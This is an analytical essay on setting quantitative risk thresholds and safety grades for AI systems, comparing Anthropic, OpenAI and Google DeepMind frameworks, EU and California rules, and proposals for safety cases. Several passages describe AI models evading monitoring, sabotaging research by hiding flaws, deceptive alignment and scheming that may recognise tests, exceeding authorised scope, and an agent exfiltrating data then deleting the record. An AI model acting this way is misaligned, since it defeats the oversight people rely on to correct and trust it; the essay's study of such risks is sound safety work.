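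Open-ended work often has no clear unsafe state for a safeguard to detect and no clear safe state to fall back on. A chatbot that advises a patient to stop taking a medicine may be right or dangerously wrong, and its words can be the same either way. To tell the difference, a safeguard would need the patient's history and as much medical knowledge as the chatbot. Blocking the answer isn't reliably safe either, because a patient who gets no answer may miss an emergency.

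Research and software are slightly easier to safeguard. A company can keep an agent's code in isolation, test it, and refuse to release it, so there is a safe state until release. But a subtle flaw may pass every test and do harm a year later, when no safeguard is monitoring the code. A misleading research result can also affect other people's decisions long after the agent has finished.

Another AI model used as the guard can read an email or a program, which helps it recognise danger. But the two models may overlook the same things, and even graders from different companies made the same error several times as often as independent graders would. Such a guard might deserve some credit for reducing risk, but it isn't separate in the way a pressure switch is.

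### Where the model has to carry the requirement

The requirement falls on the model wherever harm depends on the meaning of what it produces and nothing simpler can judge that meaning.

| Use | Can a simple guard recognise the danger? | Safe state | What carries the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the pump | Yes, from the pressure | Feed line closed | The shut-off function |
| Paying invoices | Only from the amount and the payee | Invoice unpaid | The cap for large losses, the model for small ones |
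| Writing software | Partly, by testing | Code unreleased | Isolation before release, the model for flaws the tests miss |
| Medical advice to the public | Rarely | Often none | The model |
| Research that others rely on | Rarely | Result unpublished, if anyone suspects it | The model, unless others can repeat the work |

A safety target can be harder to demonstrate when the model has to meet it alone. Suppose a hospital decides that harmful advice from a chatbot may reach a patient in at most 1 consultation in 10,000. If a doctor reviews every answer and misses one harmful answer in ten, the chatbot itself can give a harmful answer in up to 1 consultation in 1,000, and 3,000 representative consultations without one would support the claim that it meets that limit. Without the doctor, the hospital would need 30,000 such consultations, and someone with enough medical knowledge to recognise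 harmful advice would have to check them all.

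## What thresholds do AI developers and regulators use now?

A risk threshold sets a limit on how likely a particular harm may be. For example, a hospital might allow harmful advice in at most 1 consultation in 10,000. The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly use capability thresholds instead, which depend on what a model can do. Regulators often start with an even cruder measure, the amount of computing used to train the model.

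### Compute, capability and risk

Koessler and colleagues recommend a different job for each kind of threshold.

| Threshold | What it measures | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Calculations performed in training | More than 10²⁵ operations, above which the EU's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk | An early filter for models that need closer scrutiny |
| Capability | What the model can do | Helping a novice make a known biological weapon | The main trigger for extra safeguards |
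| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | One catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours | The basis for choosing capability thresholds |

The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure, and to forecast before training begins, but it is a poor guide to danger. A model's abilities are a better guide, although the danger also depends on how many people would misuse them and how well others have prepared. A risk threshold measures what people care about, and it can use one unit, such as expected deaths, for both hacking and weapons, so that a company doesn't accidentally tolerate far more risk from one than from the other. A company that sets the limit in advance also has less room to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

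Because AI risk estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

Suppose a government will tolerate one successful biological attack in 1,000 years, and ten groups a year seriously attempt one. Each attempt can then have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. A model crosses the capability threshold if it would raise a group's chance above that. If a new model would raise it to 1 in 1,000, the safeguards have to stop at least nine groups in ten. The same division gave the shut-off valve its SIL, but here experts would have to guess the number of groups and their chances of success.

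In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that AI companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause great harm, without considering how likely that harm was. Leaving out likelihood can make a threshold too strict, for example if few people would ever attempt an attack using the capability. It also makes it impossible to calculate how good the safeguards have to be.

### Anthropic's four thresholds

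The first version of Anthropic's policy, in September 2023, introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that get stricter as models become more capable. Like SILs, ASLs tied each level to measures that developers had to take. But the higher levels were unfinished. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that version 2.2 of the policy did not define the security or misuse protection that ASL-4 required.

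Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, relies much less on AI Safety Levels than earlier versions did. The July revision has four capability thresholds. For each one, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
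| Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, including filters, vetted access and security controls | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a novel weapon, with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting such threats | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security close to RAND's SL4 |
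| Enough access, autonomy and subterfuge to make sabotage with catastrophic consequences plausible | Publish the models' abilities and tendencies and how Anthropic monitors them | A strong argument that the systems won't carry out such sabotage |
| Replacing all of Anthropic's research staff at up to five times the cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress | Log and analyse all critical development work, test alignment, and pursue much stronger security | A strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, malicious staff and the models' own goals |

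None of the four rows gives a tolerated probability. They use phrases such as "strong argument" and "significantly more likely" where a SIL would use a number. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would be enough. It acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and says it would prefer outside bodies to judge.

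Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold can be hard. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the AI research threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

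Anthropic now publishes a report on all its main risks every three to six months. The headline claims in its August *Risk Report* (2026) include that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. If one reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 20 and another took it to mean 1 in 1,000, their estimates would differ by a factor of 50, which is more than the width of a SIL band. According to the blogger thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

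Anthropic also sets public goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and grades its own progress. One was to find jailbreaks in its filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. Anthropic met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The standard improves on "strong argument" because it is measurable, but it measures how good Anthropic is at finding weaknesses, not how long the filters would hold against an attacker.

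### OpenAI's levels and tiers

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. According to Stelling and colleagues, a model at High requires safeguards such as jailbreak resistance, user monitoring, and restricted access. At Critical, OpenAI also commits to halting further development until it has adequate safeguards. One threshold includes a number, though not a probability. It concerns a model that speeds up AI research so much that, for several months in a row, an improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 to o3 takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024.

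In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It has three tiers each for hacking, loss of control, and biological and other weapons, but no settled tiers yet for harmful manipulation.

| Risk | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives novices meaningful help in making known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the engineering of one without human intervention |
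| Hacking | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful weaknesses | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out novel attacks on such targets |
| Loss of control | Matches an expert on complex, sustained work and can reliably evade detection | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't rule out that it is evading control |

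Before releasing a model, OpenAI decides whether the risk that remains after its safeguards is within "acceptable levels", with a safety margin. It records its reasoning and the foreseeable changes that could invalidate it. It says it estimates the severity and probability of harm for every category except manipulation. But the acceptance rule doesn't specify what probability is acceptable, so an outsider who had the estimate couldn't tell whether the model should pass.

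OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached a new capability threshold because it couldn't rule that out. Safety engineers are similarly cautious when they refuse to assume that an ordinary controller fails less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour.

### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind sets critical capability levels (CCLs), at which it says a model poses a "heightened risk of severe harm". Stelling and colleagues report that the levels cover hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and AI research. Most of these areas have only one level.

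When a model reaches a critical capability level (CCL), Google DeepMind recommends a security level from RAND's scale and justifies it by how the harm might happen. For example, someone who stole a model that was good at AI research could use it to build even more powerful models, so the company recommends substantially stronger security. The company is less definite about protections against misuse, and lists measures that its response "may include".

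The company also has exploratory levels for misalignment, based on a model's ability to reason about how to achieve its own goals and to avoid monitoring. It deliberately sets no criteria for accepting that risk. The levels for weapons and hacking do have criteria, but these are written in words and don't include a tolerated probability.

### How an outside group scored the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI published an assessment of 12 companies' safety frameworks in December 2025. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria, from 0 per cent for something it did not mention to 100 per cent for an exemplary treatment. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its decisions. At least one researcher first scored each area, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

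| Company | Overall score | Score for risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 17% |
| Best provision from any company on each criterion | 54% | 39% |

No company expressed its tolerance for risk as a combination of probability and severity. Meta, OpenAI and Magic scored 10 per cent on that criterion. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI set a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, also without a probability. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 per cent.

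The criteria come from an earlier proposal that three of the researchers helped write, so a low score partly shows how far a company's framework is from their own idea of a good one. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third. A company gets credit for having a threshold, even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model in time. The scores measure only what companies promise in their frameworks, and Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its framework. These limits don't affect the finding about probabilities, which anyone can check by reading the documents.

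xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published in August 2025, dropped them. By then, xAI's Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking.

### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Many developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the difference between the risk with the model and the risk in some baseline without it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that companies use different baselines. Some compare a model with what people can do unaided or with the world at an earlier date, and others with their own previous model or a competitor's.

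Comparing a model with what is already available is reasonable in itself. If a model only repeats information found in any library, withholding it prevents no harm. The French GAMAB rule for railways also compares a new system with an existing one.

A threshold set relative to existing models can let the accepted risk grow as the baseline moves. Suppose each new model may be 10 per cent riskier than the riskiest one already on the market. Each step is small, but after ten releases the accepted risk is 2.6 times the original, and after 24 it is about ten times, the width of a whole SIL band. Ziosi and colleagues cite the comparison with a frog that doesn't notice the water heating up. GAMAB avoids this problem because it requires a new railway to be at least as safe as the old one, so the accepted risk can only stay the same or fall.

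Judging models by marginal risk can also make each developer's contribution look negligible. If five companies offer equally dangerous models and a terrorist needs only one, each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, even though withdrawing all five would remove the danger.

A fixed baseline prevents the drift. OpenAI's Tier 2 for weapons compares a model with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons compares it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. These dates fix how the companies measure a capability, but not how much risk they accept once a model has it. At that point, Anthropic may still take competitors into account.

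Anthropic's policy places some checks on this. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, both Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve. Anthropic must also explain how it compared itself with competitors, and has promised to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk. These measures should make any drift visible, but they don't set a point at which it must stop.

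### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act requires risk measures for the most capable general-purpose models to take account of the severity and probability of harm. Developers can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice and giving the EU's AI Office their safety frameworks. The Code requires them to define their own measurable risk tiers, based mainly on capabilities, and to add a safety margin. They must also explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and may proceed only if it is acceptable. Developers can meet these conditions without stating a probability.

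California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use internally, and to describe the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Developers choose these thresholds themselves. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

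Fining companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. A framework that limits jailbreaks to 1 per cent of attempts would be much easier to enforce than one that promises "appropriate" safeguards. OpenAI designed its governance framework to meet "baseline legal requirements" and uses the Preparedness Framework for practices that go further. According to thezvi, Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, says that the company's separate compliance framework has no binding provisions on the internal use of its models.

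Nuclear operators don't have this incentive, because regulators set their risk limits.

### How the thresholds held up in 2026

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, and to pausing training if it couldn't. Version 3 of the policy dropped that unconditional commitment before any threshold had forced Anthropic to stop. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

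Anthropic still promises to delay if it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the AI research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic has a strong argument for safety or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. The earlier policy also had an exception, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another company had reached the same capability without equivalent protection.

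Calvin, whose objections thezvi reports, describes the change as abandoning unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. The research centre GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, considers it better on balance to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. Honesty helps anyone trying to predict what Anthropic will do. But the policy's promise to delay applies only when Anthropic is clearly ahead, which is when it would be easiest to keep. The policy also has commitments for cases where Anthropic can be confident that its competitors are following the industry-wide recommendations, but it makes no unconditional promise to follow those recommendations if competitors don't.

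OpenAI's Critical level faced its first test in August. According to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical for hacking, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. It confirmed the designation on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities.

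This is partly how integrity levels work, because a higher grade requires better protection but doesn't ban the plant. The plant owner must also show that the protection reduces the risk to a stated target. OpenAI had published no such target for Astra, so outsiders could see that it had added safeguards but couldn't tell whether they were enough.

Later in September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers could not have settled whether to release it, because they grade what a model is able to do rather than what it does, and they don't limit how often it may exceed its instructions. The decision seems to have been cautious, but different management could have released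 the model after seeing the same results.

Anthropic also slowed down without a threshold requiring it. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that in November the company postponed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay. The same month, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, said that Anthropic had activated part of its scaling policy. It also mentions criticism of the company for racing towards AI that can build itself, so the AI research threshold may be involved.

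Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because developers' choices change the odds. That is true, but it isn't an argument against risk thresholds. The shut-off valve's failure rate also depends on how often technicians test it, and they use the target rate to decide how often to do so.

### Safety cases before training

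Both companies now want governments to impose some requirements. Amodei's proposed law would make companies assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they start training a new frontier model, and would let regulators block training or release if they judged the risk unacceptable. In September 2026, OpenAI called for developers to produce safety cases before frontier training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

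Stelling and colleagues describe three arguments that a safety case for advanced AI can use: that the model lacks dangerous abilities, that the safeguards would prevent harm even if it had them, or that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. Before training, there is no model to test, so an argument about its abilities or intentions would rest on forecasts from earlier models. Those forecasts are weakest when a new model is much more capable than its predecessors. Developers can test some safeguards in advance, such as the isolation of the computers or the monitoring of the model's actions, by having an earlier model or human experts try to defeat them. A safety case written before training would probably have to rely mostly on these safeguards, and the developer would need to update it as the model's abilities became clear.

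"Safe enough" also needs a definition. A nuclear operator can compare the estimates in its safety case with limits that the regulator has published. If a law required AI developers to write safety cases but let each one choose what risk was acceptable, regulators would receive better arguments than they do now, but would still have no agreed standard for rejecting one.

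## What would graded alignment targets look like, and who objects to them?

Copying the method carmakers use could give regulators an agreed standard. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard's severity, exposure and controllability, then look up the grade in a table. Nobody has adopted such a table for AI alignment, but one is easy to draft and try on real jobs.

### A trial table

Severity needs a new definition, because ISO 26262 rates only physical injuries. A wrongly refused refund injures nobody, so it would rate S0 and need no grade. *Safe for Whom?* (2025), which evaluates how safe language models are for real users, uses a seven-point severity scale that includes financial harm. A small loss scores 2, job loss or major debt scores 5, and death or complete financial ruin scores 7. The trial table groups scores of 2 to 4 as S1, 5 and 6 as S2, and 7 as S3.

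Exposure is E4, as for cars, if the system spends more than a tenth of its working time in situations where the failure could do harm. Controllability is C1 if somebody can reliably stop or reverse the failure before it hurts anyone, C2 if somebody usually can, and C3 if nobody can. The sum of the three class numbers sets the grade as in ISO 26262, with 7 giving grade A and 10 giving grade D.

| Use | Hazard | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Grade |
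|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service assistant that can issue refunds | It refuses a refund that the company owes | S1 | E4 | C2 | A |
| Coding agent that can change a hospital's live servers | It deletes the patients' medication records | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| Agent that does AI research for its developer | It hides a flaw in the training of the next model | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |

The refund assistant rates C2 because most customers will complain and get their money, though some will give up. For the coding agent, if hospital staff can usually restore the records from a backup before anyone gets the wrong medicine, controllability improves to C2 and the grade drops to C. If an engineer reliably checks every change before it takes effect, the grade drops to B. The unsupervised agent would also get B on an online shop's servers, where a failure would be S1.

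The research agent is harder to supervise because the flaw might do nothing for months. By then the developer could have released the new model and used it to help train another.

### What evidence would each grade require?

ISO 26262 has tables of recommended methods for each ASIL. An AI version could work the same way, with each grade adding to the requirements of the one below.

| Grade | Added evidence | Tests without a dangerous failure |
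|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quality process | Normal testing, and a log of every action | No set number |
| A | A hazard analysis, and proof that the system has only the permissions it needs | 300 |
| B | A shut-off that staff have tried, and resistance to a determined amateur attacker | 3,000 |
| C | A safeguard that doesn't rely on AI, resistance to a skilled professional, and assessors from outside the team | 30,000 |
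| D | Assessors from outside the company with full access, and an analysis of many copies failing together | 300,000 |

*Singapore Consensus 2026*, a report from Singapore's AI safety institute, lists principles for AI agents that match several of these requirements, such as least privilege, auditability, interruptibility and adversarial resilience. The test numbers come from the rule of three, and the limits range from 1 failure in 100 at grade A to 1 in 100,000 at grade D. The limits apply to the model and its safeguards together, so a company doesn't have to rely on the model alone.

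One person could gather the refund assistant's evidence in about 25 hours by checking 300 past decisions at five minutes each. The coding agent would need 300,000 rehearsals on a copy of the hospital's servers. Computers could run them, and a script could check afterwards whether the records were intact. But it would be much cheaper for the hospital to have an engineer approve each change, which would cut the requirement to 3,000 rehearsals. A table like this is useful partly because it gives companies a reason to make failures easier to stop.

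Nobody could produce grade D evidence for the research agent. If checking each piece of work for a hidden flaw took two hours, 300,000 reviews would take one person about 300 working years. The reviewer might also miss a flaw, since a misaligned agent would have disguised it as ordinary work.

### Where the table fails

All three uses have the same exposure rating, because an AI agent is almost always doing the job in which it could fail, whereas a car is on a motorway only some of the time. The rating adds 4 to every total, so it doesn't separate the three uses or reflect how widely each is used. Suppose two refund assistants each make a harmful mistake once in 100,000 conversations. Both get grade A, even if one has a thousand conversations a day and hurts somebody about every 100 days, while the other has a billion and hurts 10,000 people a day.

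Engineers could rate narrower situations instead, such as how often fraudsters contact the assistant. But fraudsters would contact it more often once they learned it was easy to fool, so the rating could be wrong within weeks of release.

Controllability gets worse as agents get faster. Suppose the coding agent makes a change every five seconds and an engineer takes ten minutes to understand an alert. The agent will have made 120 changes before the engineer responds, or 1,200 if the supplier makes the model ten times faster. The grade could rise from C to D even though the model is no more likely to make a mistake on any one change. Requiring the engineer to approve every change would not help at that speed, because the engineer would have only half a second for each one.

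The worst problem is at the top of the severity scale, where S3 covers both the death of one patient and the death of everyone on Earth. This does little harm in car design, because a faulty car can kill only a limited number of people and engineers can use physical measures to judge severity. For example, *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on hazard analysis for cars, assigns S3 to any hazard that involves a pedestrian or cyclist, or another vehicle whose speed differs from the car's by at least 30 kilometres an hour. No measurement of a research agent would show how many people a hidden flaw could kill.

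Adding more classes doesn't solve this. If S3 covered up to 10 deaths and each new class covered ten times as many, the table would need nine more classes to reach the world's population. If each class also cut the permitted failure rate tenfold, the ASIL D hardware target of one failure in 100 million hours would become one in 10¹⁷ hours, or about 11 trillion years.

### Published schemes

*Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) probably contains the published scheme most like the trial table. It grades the use of language models in engineering work by autonomy and impact. Autonomy runs from 0, where the model only improves what a person has written, to 3, where it acts without human oversight. Impact is low, medium or high. The two ratings combine to give one of four risk levels, each with its own precautions. At minimal risk, people can use the model under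 normal quality management. High risk requires comprehensive validation, fallback mechanisms and human oversight that remains possible at all times. The oversight requirement is hard to reconcile with the highest autonomy level.

Otten and colleagues compare impact to severity and autonomy to controllability. They suggest that exposure could mean how often or how widely people use the model, but their grid leaves it out. Omitting exposure avoids a rating that never changes, but the grid still doesn't distinguish a thousand users from a billion. The coding agent and the research agent would both be high risk, so the top level has the same problem as grade D.

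*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) grades what a system may do on its own from 0 to 4. At level 3, the system may carry out acts of low or moderate criticality without continuous supervision, but must pass anything outside its domain to people, who need enough capacity to handle those cases. At level 4, it may also carry out highly critical acts within a bounded domain, subject to a rule about reversibility. The hospital's coding agent might qualify for level 4 if staff could undo its changes. The research agent probably wouldn't, since nobody can reverse the effects of a model that other people have already used.

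Other researchers grade what agents have done. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) scores the worst action an agent took during an attack, from L0, where it refuses the attacker's instruction, to L6, where its actions grow more severe step by step. One L6 example is an agent that sends data to an outside address and then deletes the record of doing so. One defence stopped every attack by the usual pass-or-fail measure, but the scores showed that it still let the agent act outside its scope. A panel of AI judges mostly reproduced the scores, but all of them tended to overlook chains of escalating actions.

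These scores would make the severity rating less speculative, but only for harm that has already occurred in a test. How analysts combine the scores also matters. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) has an AI model score each error from 0 to 10, while *Defining AI Agents* (2026) defines risk as the probability of a violation times its expected severity. If a company used those scores as the severity in that formula, one error that scored 10, such as deleting a hospital's records, would count the same as ten trivial errors that scored 1.

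Other proposals stay closer to the SIL scale. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, treat a machine learning model as a statistical model whose errors use up part of the function's failure allowance. If a function may fail once in 100 demands and its hardware fails 4 times in 1,000, the model may fail up to 6 times in 1,000. The survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) instead supports a call for a new definition, such as an "AI-SIL".

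### Import the existing limits in full

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI does not need its own, more lenient scale. Writing mainly about military uses, they want systems built on general-purpose models to meet the same kind of risk thresholds as other defence and safety-critical systems, and give the SIL table as an example. They would also object to the phrase "alignment target", because alignment concerns what a system is trying to do, whereas safety concerns its effects on people and their surroundings in a particular use. They point out that aviation regulators certify a particular type of aircraft against particular requirements, not vehicles in general.

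Khlaaf and Myers West also want elected representatives, courts and civil society to set the risk limits for AI, and say that technology companies have been setting their own. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found nuclear risk analysis and thought that a technologist's job in a democracy ends with measuring the risk. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 1 death per 10,000 people per year, the same as HSE's limit for the public. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a limit because AI fails in different and less predictable ways.

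Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026, first published in 2023) applies the usual functional-safety steps to AI, from analyzing hazards to setting a target SIL for a safety function. For example, a hospital might require a backup system that restores deleted records within an hour and fails at most once in 1,000 demands.

This approach would keep AI out of many jobs. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, says that AI models typically aim for 80 to 99 per cent accuracy, while a SIL 4 function must have fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour. A model that made one decision an hour and got 1 per cent dangerously wrong would fail a million times too often. According to the paper, this is why railways don't yet use AI for critical jobs such as detecting obstacles on the track. Khlaaf and Myers West would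 presumably approve.

Their position is weakest for the research agent. They regard "existential" risks as speculative and claims about an AI system's intentions as unverifiable, so there is no established limit to borrow. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which came after their paper, makes it harder to dismiss harm from agents acting without instructions, though it isn't evidence about extinction.

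### Keep the grades and drop the numbers

If the evidence table had no column of test numbers, it would resemble DO-178C, which grades aircraft software without failure rates. Navaie takes a similar view of alignment.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that standards such as ISO 26262 define how much assurance work a given level of risk requires, but no such standard exists for the most capable AI models, so their developers decide for themselves how much is enough. The paper predicts that developers will need different arguments as models become more dangerous. They can now argue that a model lacks the ability to cause a particular harm, but later they will have to argue that their safeguards control the model, then that the model is trustworthy, and eventually that people can defer to the judgement of AI systems.

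Dropping the numbers prevents a company from advertising a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 based on 300,000 tests that don't resemble real use. But it removes a useful check, because a hospital could have the backup, outside assessors and attack trials and still have an agent that damaged records once a month. This loss is greatest in jobs like handling refunds, where failures are easy to count.

### Write a full safety case

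Feakins, Habli and Morgan, safety researchers at the University of York, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that AI developers have borrowed the name "safety case" without most of the method. In other industries, they write, engineers build the case from the start of development and maintain it until the system is retired. AI developers mostly argue, just before release, that tests have found nothing wrong. Firing birds at an aircraft engine, for example, is only one step in showing that it is safe, and the engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design.

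They find faults in particular cases too. In one published template, the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack has evidence but no argument connecting the two. Other work counts a harm as catastrophic only if it causes billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the harm reaches that size. A scale with several severity classes, like the trial table's, avoids this problem.

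Feakins and colleagues see Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's critical capability levels as possible counterparts to safety integrity levels (SILs), but say the industry has no standards for the hazards behind them. They think developing such standards could be valuable, despite long-standing doubts about SILs.

Their worked example starts from the goal that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It examines two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, in which a model appears aligned while pursuing other aims, and the ability to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, the argument sets goals for controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, and links each goal to evidence.

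In a simpler illustration for the weapons hazard, the developer first notes that it can't remove all the dangerous information from the training data. It then trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Because some of these requests will still succeed, it adds training in which the model reasons about safety rules. Finally, whoever is responsible for the risk decides whether to accept what remains, including side effects such as the model flattering users more.

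For deceptive behaviour, Feakins and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research and OpenAI that trained models against covert actions, and say the developer might accept any remaining scheming as residual risk. The results of that training would be a poor basis for accepting the risk, since the models may have recognised the tests. The worked example uses evidence from existing research rather than from one system, so it shows how to organise an argument, not that any model is safe.

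A safety case can also become a formality. Feakins and colleagues call this "paper safety" and cite the official review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases harm developers' thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper case is built from such evidence, gathered throughout development.

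### Admit that nobody knows the limits

In their 2025 essay *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that most projects have bounded results. A bridge collapse can't kill a billion people, for example. Developers of frontier AI, they argue, don't know the bounds they are working within. The essay gives their own views rather than those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI.

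Collman and colleagues compare AI development to crossing a minefield, where it isn't enough to avoid the mines you can detect. They reviewed five companies' frameworks, the newest from March 2025, and found that most dealt with identified dangers but made little allowance for unidentified ones. Anthropic, for example, left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it didn't yet understand the capability well enough. Collman and colleagues don't accept that reason, though they would have accepted a well-supported claim that the risk was below some percentage.

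Lists of dangerous capabilities have a similar gap. Google DeepMind looked for the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause a given harm. Collman and colleagues reply that there may be no single minimum. Expert knowledge of biology might be enough to engineer a pathogen, but so might an exceptional ability to learn new skills, or to plan and delegate. A developer who watches for one could miss the others. The trial table has the same weakness because it grades only the hazards somebody thought of.

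Despite their pessimism, they want each company to publish its estimates of the total risk, the reliability of its safeguards and the risk it will accept, and to explain how it reached them, even if the estimates are guesses. They expect honest estimates to show that the risk is unacceptable. The companies have since revised their frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues later found that none of 12 companies stated a tolerated probability of harm.

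### Where the four positions part

| Position | Is severity bounded? | Can anyone know the failure rate? | Is a false number worse than none? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import the limits (Khlaaf and Myers West) | Yes, within a stated use | Yes, or the system shouldn't do the job | A safety claim needs both a number and evidence |
| Drop the numbers (Navaie) | It can at least be ranked | Not for a general-purpose model | Yes, or there would be no reason to drop it |
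| Write a full safety case (Feakins and colleagues) | Perhaps not | Often not, so arguments in words are acceptable | The reasoning matters more than the number |
| Admit ignorance (Collman and colleagues) | No | Only as a guess | No, because others can criticise a published guess |

Feakins and colleagues say that if there were even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, its severity "would appear to be infinite". They suggest that ALARP eases this difficulty, but no cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite harm, so on that assumption a developer could never release the model under ALARP. If the severity is finite, release depends on the probability of catastrophe, which Feakins and colleagues doubt existing quantitative methods can estimate.

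There is less disagreement about rates than the table suggests, because the positions concern different jobs. A company can measure how often its refund assistant makes mistakes, and none of the four positions gives it a reason not to. For the research agent, Khlaaf and Myers West would probably say a system nobody can verify shouldn't do critical work. Collman and colleagues would want the developer to stop if the estimated risk exceeded the benefits. Either rule could keep the agent from working, although Khlaaf and Myers West think the fear of extinction is speculative and Collman and colleagues think extinction is likely.

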